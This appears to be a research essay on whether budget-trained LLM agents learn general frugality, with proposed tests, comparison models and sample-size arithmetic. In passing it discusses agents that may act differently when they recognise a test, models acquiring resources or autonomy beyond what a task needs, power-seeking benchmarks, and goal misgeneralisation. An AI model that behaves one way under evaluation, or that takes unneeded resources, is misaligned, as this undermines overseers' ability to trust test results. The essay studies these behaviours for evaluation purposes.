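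But an agent that follows budgets may have learned only how to respond to one familiar sentence with a number in it. Suppose an agent trained on token budgets is told it may spend 2 cents and that tokens cost $10 per million. An agent that understands budgets would work out that it can afford 2,000 tokens, while one that has learned to treat small numbers as strict limits might stop almost immediately. No published experiment appears to train an agent on a budget in one unit and test it in another, or to rename the resource while leaving everything else the same. The nearest result is Wang and Xu's test, which replaced coloured balls with coins and arrows, but that changed the objects the model could invest in, not the budget.

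A fixed habit of brevity is the easiest thing for an agent to learn, because the agent doesn't have to read a budget, identify which resource is metered or estimate what a task needs. When every training task has the same unstated limit, stopping early is often enough. The small model trained on three problems at a time probably learned this habit, since its average response never exceeded the training limit, even when it had five problems to solve.

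### Experiments that count one resource and measure another

The most informative experiment would charge an agent for one resource and then measure its use of a substitute. A few studies come close. The table includes results from earlier sections and a newer experiment from *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026).

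| What the training reward discouraged | Uncounted quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to mathematics, code and logic problems (Li and colleagues) | Rounds per software-repair task | Fell from 110 to 96 |
| Unusually long answers to mathematics problems (Wu, Chen and colleagues) | Steps per function-calling task | Stayed at about 3 |
| Tool calls and missed evidence (Ye and colleagues) | Tokens | Fell |
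| Turns over budget (Lamb and colleagues) | API calls per turn | About 1.9 at a tight budget, against 1 without the charge |
| Answers in "thinking" mode (Tu and colleagues) | Text in "non-thinking" answers | Nearly as long as answers in thinking mode |

Uncounted quantities that usually accompany the counted one fell or stayed the same, while uncounted quantities that could replace it rose or stayed high. None of these results shows an agent saving on an uncounted resource that it could have used to avoid a charge.

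Li and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence that frugality generalises, because the training tasks had no rounds to save. They penalised length only on problems the model solved in every attempt. An answer no longer than the median for that problem earned the full reward of 1, and the reward fell steadily to 0 for the longest answer. If the median was 2,000 tokens and the longest answer was 4,000, an answer of 3,000 tokens would earn 0.5.

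The researchers trained MiMo-V2-Flash (309 billion parameters, 15 billion active at a time) for 80 steps on problems that involved no agent work. They then tested it as a software agent on SWE-bench Verified with its thinking mode turned off. It used 13% fewer rounds, and its success rate fell from 73.4% to 72.3%.

This result suggests that the model learned something broader than "write fewer tokens in mathematics", but other explanations are possible. Rounds and tokens may be closely linked on this benchmark. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that raising a model's reasoning effort increases both tokens and turns on SWE-bench Verified, but adds tokens and hardly any turns on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, so a test on τ²-bench would have been more revealing. Li and colleagues also compared the trained model with its starting point, not with a model given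 the same extra training without a length penalty, so some of the change may have come from the extra training.

The agent used fewer rounds, although one that had learned to save only the tokens it was charged for might have used more. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) finds that agents that think briefly tend to call tools often, while those that think longer make fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeed. Charging for tokens could therefore push an agent towards brief thought and frequent calls. The experiment was not a hard test of this prediction, however, because thinking mode was off and the agent had less reasoning to replace with calls.

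In a second experiment, Li and colleagues applied the same length penalty directly to a software agent with thinking turned on. Its average run shrank from 105,000 tokens to 34,200 and from 96 rounds to 46, while its success rate fell from 72.1% to 70.3%. Tokens per round fell by about a third, from 1,094 to 743, so most of the reduction came from taking fewer rounds. This doesn't show that the agent learned to limit rounds as such, because every round contains tokens and skipping one reduced the penalty.

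The same training could also teach a model to do less work of any kind. In Li and colleagues' related experiments on how long to continue, accuracy eventually collapsed in every case, and the models gave wrong answers immediately, without reasoning. This reward never scores a correct answer below a wrong one, so the collapse probably happened because GRPO compares attempts only within a group. It penalises the longer attempts when the whole group succeeds, but no attempts when the whole group fails. Shortening generalises so well that it can look like thrift, but Li and colleagues suggest that this is also why the habit of answering without reasoning spread quickly.

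### Remedies that researchers have tested

Varying the penalties during training might teach an agent to weigh them instead of memorising one response. Ding and colleagues, who developed Calibrate-Then-Act, tried this by training Qwen3-8B on 1,400 file-reading tasks, each repeated with four different penalties for running code. A test of the file's format multiplied the reward by d, a number between 0.5 and 1, and running the code multiplied it by d^ρ, where ρ was 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. With d at 0.8, running the code cut the reward by 11% when ρ was 0.5 and by 59% when ρ was 4, while a test always cut it by 20%.

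The trained agent never ran its code before testing, whatever the ratio of the penalties. An agent that adapted to these penalties would sometimes run its code straight away when the penalty for doing so was low, and test first when it was high. Training reduced the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13, but the agent didn't learn when to change its approach.

When the prompt included estimates of the likely file format, the agent did respond to the prices, though its average reward after training rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. The effect was much larger in the game of hidden prizes, where the untrained model followed the best strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and in 94% with them. Varied prices therefore seem to help only when the agent also has the information needed to act on them. Even then, learning to respond to visible prices doesn't make the agent save on resources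 that have no price.

Leaving the budget out of the prompt has had mixed results, as the training on three problems at a time showed. The Kimi Team's Toggle also drops the charge in alternate phases. Much depends on whether the reward still includes a charge when the prompt states no budget, because an agent that is still charged has a reason to save without being told. If the charge disappears too, the agent can learn to save only when it sees a budget, which is budget-following.

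### Remedies that remain untested

Training one agent on several resources is the most direct proposal, but changing which resource is charged from task to task might not be enough. Suppose half the tasks charge 0.03 per call and half charge 0.03 per thousand tokens. If the agent knows which charge applies, it can replace a call with 2,000 tokens whenever only calls are charged, gaining 0.03 each time, and so it learns to look for the uncharged resource.

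If the agent doesn't know which charge applies, the same substitution gains 0.03 half the time and loses 0.06 the other half, for an average loss of 0.015, so the agent has a reason to save on both resources. Charging for both in every task would have much the same effect and be simpler to run. Neither design charges for a third resource, so an agent could still learn to save on only those two.

Explaining the costs in words might affect whether an agent also saves on resources that aren't counted. Betley and colleagues showed that the same answers can teach a model different things depending on the reason given in the prompt. An agent told that one service charges for every request has a reason to save on that service alone, while an agent told that the user dislikes waste has a reason to save other resources too, even if both make the same small number of calls. Nobody appears to have tested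 whether this difference affects how agents use uncounted resources.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish specifications of how their models should behave, and a developer could include a rule in such a document such as "use no more of any resource than the task needs". Training could then reward the model when a judge finds that it followed the rule, which could cover resources that no meter tracks. The judge would still have to decide what the task needed and how to weigh one resource against another. It could also miss resource use that doesn't appear in the record of the run, such as the load on someone else's server.

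No published experiment appears to compare an agent trained with such a principle to one trained with a meter alone. A fair comparison would remove the principle from the prompt before testing both agents, because an agent that can still read the principle may only be following another instruction.

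## How to test a budget-trained agent for frugality

In training, an agent that has learned to be frugal in general can behave just like one that has learned to follow a budget, to save only what is metered, or always to be brief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this problem goal-environment ambiguity. Testers can tell which of the four an agent learned only by using tasks on which they lead to different behaviour.

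Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call such situations "distinguishing". They prove that if these are rare enough in training, an agent can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still earn close to the highest possible reward. For example, if only 2% of training tasks need more than 5 calls, an agent that always stops at 5 loses at most 2 percentage points of success. New tasks from the same source would contain just as few distinguishing situations, so an evaluator has to build them.

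### Comparison models

A claim that training made an agent economical depends on what the agent is compared with. Three comparison models, all tested with the same prompts and tools, account for different parts of a saving:

- The untrained model shows how much the whole training run changed.
- A model trained on the same tasks for success alone, with a generous output cap, shows what reinforcement learning does without any pressure to save.
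- A model trained for success alone with the budget-trained agent's output cap shows what the cap does. Any further saving comes from the charge.

Training an agent for success alone can increase its resource use. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that such training eventually raised the number of tool-calling turns by 65%. A developer who compared a budget-trained agent only with a model trained this way would count the removal of that increase as a reduction in use. An output cap can also contribute to a reduction in tokens. In the LACONIC experiments, a control with a cap and no length penalty achieved 62% of the token reduction.

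Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives a similar reason for using a matched control. Kaplan fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice to see whether their behaviour changed elsewhere. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on correct advice lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points with reasoning turned off. Kaplan therefore compared the model trained on harmful advice with the one trained on correct advice, not with the original.

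The evaluator should also check the test itself. Kaplan ran every model twice and compared the two samples, which should differ only by chance. To check that their benchmark could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues prompted models to seek power, and the benchmark detected it every time. For frugality, an evaluator could instruct the untrained model to use no more of any resource than the task needs. A test that doesn't detect the effect of this instruction is unlikely to detect frugality learned in training.

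### Six tests and what they predict

Suppose an agent trained with a budget of 5 calls now makes 4 calls on routine tasks, which is all they need. The success-only model makes 12. The evaluator changes one condition at a time:

1. No message: remove the budget from the prompt.
2. No penalty: keep the budget, but say that exceeding it has no consequences.
3. New resource: set a budget for reasoning tokens and make calls free.
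4. New prices: make calls cheap and reasoning expensive, with a generous budget in money.
5. Free extra: offer a resource that costs nothing and that the task doesn't need.
6. Hard task: give a task that needs 20 calls, with a budget of 50.

| Test | General frugality | Budget-following | Meter-specific saving | Fixed habit of brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | About 4 calls | About 12 calls | About 4 calls | About 4 calls |
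| No penalty | About 4 calls | About 12 calls, if it believes the prompt | About 4 calls | About 4 calls |
| New resource | Few calls, few tokens | Tokens within budget, more calls | Few calls, tokens over budget | Few calls, few tokens |
| New prices | More calls, less reasoning, low total cost | Any mix the budget allows | Few calls, long reasoning | No change |
| Free extra | Leaves it | Takes it as often as the success-only model | Takes it as often as the success-only model | Seldom takes it, because attempts are short |
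| Hard task | About 20 calls | Between 20 and 50 calls | About 20 calls, or fewer with more reasoning | Stops after about 4 calls and fails |

No single test is enough, because each leaves some pairs of lessons looking alike or depends on a further assumption:

| Pair | Tests that separate them | Tests that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Frugality and budget-following | No message, no penalty, new resource, new prices, free extra | Hard task, unless the agent wastes the larger budget |
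| Frugality and meter-specific saving | New resource, new prices, free extra | No message, no penalty, hard task |
| Frugality and brevity | New prices, hard task | No message, no penalty, new resource, free extra |
| Budget-following and meter-specific saving | No message, no penalty, new resource, new prices | Free extra, hard task |
| Budget-following and brevity | All six | None |
| Meter-specific saving and brevity | New resource, new prices, free extra, hard task | No message, no penalty |

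An evaluator who can run only three tests should remove the message, change the resource and give a hard task, since together these separate every pair. Even all six tests can't distinguish general frugality from a habit of saving only the resources tested. An agent that passes when the resources are calls and reasoning tokens might still waste storage or a person's time.

### Designing each test

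Removing the penalty at test time has no effect by itself, because the agent receives no reward during a test. The prompt has to say that overspending carries no penalty. This change keeps nearly all of the wording the same, whereas removing the whole budget message also removes any advice it contained. If the agent still stays within the stated budget, it may be frugal, doubt the statement, or react to the number without considering what it means.

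Another version of this test trains the agent further with the message but no penalty, and measures how long the saving lasts. A slow return to higher spending would not prove general frugality, because a narrow habit of saving calls could also persist. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to seek one object in a maze and then another, and what the agents learned to value in the first stage still influenced their choices after the second.

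The test with a new resource works only if reasoning can replace calls. To check this, the evaluator can tell the untrained model to use few calls and see whether its reasoning gets longer. The evaluator should also lift any cap on reasoning used in training, because under a cap like the one Lamb and colleagues used, an agent that saves only on calls could also look frugal with tokens.

*CostBench* has a suitable design for testing agents on new prices, because it sets fresh prices for every task and offers several routes to the same result. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed other things that trained agents could rely on. They replaced tool names with random identifiers, and they changed a tool's rule from multiplying by 0.5 to multiplying by 0.1 without changing how the agent called it. An evaluator could also change the unit of a budget. If each call takes 3 credits, 30 credits are enough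 for 10 calls, but an agent that reacts only to the number might try to make 30. If each call takes 10 cents, $5 is enough for 50 calls, but the same agent might stop at 5.

An agent that fails this test may just be bad at the arithmetic. To check, the evaluator can replay the run, as *BAGEN* does, and ask the agent how many calls its budget allows.

If a test offers the agent an extra resource for free, the evaluator has to establish that the task doesn't need it. Zeng, You and colleagues had each model attempt problems eight times without tools and classed a problem as simple if at least half the answers were right. When tools became available, models called them an average of 0.93 times per simple problem in a test of school mathematics. One model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 3.09 calls. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.10, so training could remove little waste from it.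 An evaluator should choose tasks on which the comparison models are wasteful, and use the same tasks for every model.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compares answers to 500 queries with and without a related but unnecessary tool available. Because the query stays the same, any change in the answer comes from the tool. The evaluator should record answers as well as calls, since a model can fail to answer even without calling the tool.

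An agent can also acquire resources, such as a larger quota, without using them. Kaplan asked chat models 30 questions, each worded six ways, to see whether they would decline resources, access or autonomy beyond what a task needed. Azarm and colleagues watched what models did on system-administration tasks. Questions are easier to run, but an agent's answers may not match its actions, so a claim about an agent should rest mainly on its actions.

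A hard task should be one that the success-only model solves with about 20 calls but fails when a program stops it after 5. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built easy, medium and hard tasks and confirmed the levels by making models answer without tools. Some of the hard questions are about invented events, which no model could have learned about in training. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked models to use them sparingly, one 4-billion-parameter model lost 17 points of accuracy per saved call on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Testers can calculate the same ratio for a trained agent. If the agent has learned general frugality, the ratio should be close to zero at every level of difficulty, because the agent would cut only calls that don't help.

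### Estimating what each resource is worth to the agent

An agent may have learned a mixture of the four lessons. Brown and Young's method suggests a way to measure the mixture. They placed each maze agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. They then fitted one score per object, so that

chance of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

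where σ is the logistic function. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

An evaluator could offer a language agent two routes that both solve the task but use different resources, and fit

score of a route = −(a × calls + b × thousands of tokens)

The weights a and b measure how strongly the agent avoids using one more call and 1,000 more tokens. If it is equally likely to choose 3 calls with 1,000 tokens or 2 calls with 3,000 tokens, then 3a + b = 2a + 3b, so a = 2b and the agent treats one call as equivalent to 2,000 tokens. If it had learned to save only calls, the metered resource, b would be zero and it would choose the route with fewer calls however many tokens that route used. If the fitted weights fail to predict choices between new pairs of routes, the agent doesn't trade calls against tokens at a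 stable rate. The maze agents were small networks trained on images, so their consistency doesn't show that language agents would be consistent.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on 200 tasks each. The comparison model averages 12 calls, and the standard deviation is 6 for both models. The standard error of each average is 6/√200 = 0.42, and the standard error of the difference is

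√(0.42² + 0.42²) = 0.6 calls

A 10% saving is 1.2 calls, or two standard errors. If the test measures that saving, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 2.38 calls, which barely excludes zero. A test of this size would detect a true saving of 10% only about half the time. It would detect a true saving 80% of the time only if the saving were at least 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.68 calls or 14%.

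Pairing by task makes the test more precise. Both models attempt the same tasks, and the evaluator calculates the difference on each one, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks needing more calls than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

where the correlation measures how closely the two models agree on which tasks are expensive.

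| Correlation | Standard error | Smallest saving detected 80% of the time with 200 tasks | Tasks needed to detect a 10% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or unpaired) | 0.60 calls | 14% | 392 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 calls | 10% | 196 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 calls | 7% | 98 |

Chance differences between runs limit how strong the correlation can be. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive run of a coding task generally costs twice as much as the cheapest. Repeating each task and averaging the runs reduces this noise. But if new tasks cost no more to run than repeats, running 800 different tasks once each gives a more precise result than running 200 tasks four times each, because it also averages out differences in how training affects each task.

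When calculating standard errors, evaluators should count several tasks in the same app, or several wordings of one request, as one group. Miller found that ignoring links between related questions could make a standard error look a third of its true size.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. Six tests against three comparison models make 18 comparisons. If these were independent and there were no real differences between the models, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 60%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction, which would require the smallest of the 18 p-values to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003.

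A non-significant result is not enough to show that use of an uncounted resource did not rise. Suppose reasoning increased by 100 tokens from an average of 1,000, with a standard error of 150. The 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 147 to a rise of 347. A researcher using Kaplan's method would report a change of no more than 347 tokens in either direction, which does not rule out an increase of nearly 35%.

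All these calculations concern one trained agent. A claim about a training method also requires several runs, because runs with the same reward can differ, as Lamb and colleagues' did.

### What to report

The invented results below assume a budget of 6 calls, at 0.4 cents per call and 1 cent per thousand reasoning tokens. The agents could exceed the budget because no program enforced it.

| Measure | Untrained | Success only | Same cap, no charge | Budget-trained |
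|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 52% | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| Within-budget success | 14% | 13% | 24% | 57% |
| Compliance | 20% | 15% | 30% | 88% |
| Average overrun, when over budget | 129% | 160% | 102% | 25% |
| Tool calls | 12 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Reasoning tokens | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 3,400 |
| Cost per task | 6.8¢ | 7.7¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.4¢ |

The developer could truthfully claim a 64% cut in tool calls compared with the success-only model. Adding the charge halved the calls relative to the model with the same cap, but it cut the cost by only 8% because the agent reasoned for longer. The training clearly taught the agent to stay within its budget, but these figures are poor evidence of general frugality.

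Staying within budget is little evidence of frugality if the program stops every run at the budget. Lamb and colleagues set their turn limits in AppWorld above the largest step budgets used in training, so that overspending would be visible. These limits still cap the overrun an evaluator can observe, at 38% for a budget of 29 steps and a limit of 40 turns.

A test report should give the average overrun and the number of runs it is based on. Lamb and colleagues ran each of 168 tasks four times, for 672 runs at each budget. At 95% compliance, only about 34 of those would be over budget, so a few extreme runs could dominate the average. A developer who sells several budget levels should report these figures for each level.

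### Other explanations for a saving

Advice in the prompt can produce a saving that looks like an effect of the budget. An evaluator can separate the two effects by testing four prompts: one with the budget number and the advice, one with only the number, one with only the advice, and one with neither. The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, because other changes to it can also affect token use. In coding tasks, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that reducing a full specification to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, about three times the 10% saving in the sample-size example.

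An agent may spend less because it has become less capable and gives up sooner. Averaging calls over solved tasks alone can also make lost ability look like frugality, because the tasks the agent can no longer solve drop out of the average. Suppose a model needs 4 calls on each of 100 easy tasks and 20 on each of 100 hard ones, for an average of 12. If it loses the ability to solve the hard tasks, its average per solved task falls by two-thirds, to 4, even though it handles the easy tasks as before. Comparing calls only on tasks solved both before and after the change would show no saving, and the success rate would reveal the lost ability.

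If an agent fails hard tasks after a few calls, training may have taught it to stop early or damaged its ability to solve them. To help tell which, the evaluator can instruct it to keep working and use at least 20 calls. If it then succeeds, it still has the ability and had been stopping too soon. If it still fails, both explanations remain possible, because the habit may be too strong for one instruction to overcome.

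Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and offering an unneeded resource for free makes a test easy to recognise. Two judge models rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Across the 30 questions about taking resources, however, these ratings had essentially no correlation with how much a model's behaviour changed. That is reassuring but doesn't rule out an effect, since nearly all the questions looked like tests. An evaluator can place the extra resource among the agent's ordinary tools and compare the results with records of normal use.

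Whether the model reasons before it answers can matter even more. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful, then measured how often it declined resources it didn't need. The rate was within about 1 percentage point of the control's with reasoning on, but 30 points lower with reasoning off. An agent could likewise seem frugal only when it can reason, so the tests should cover both settings. This is especially important for an agent trained to save tokens, because a tight budget may cut short the reasoning that keeps it from taking more than it needs.
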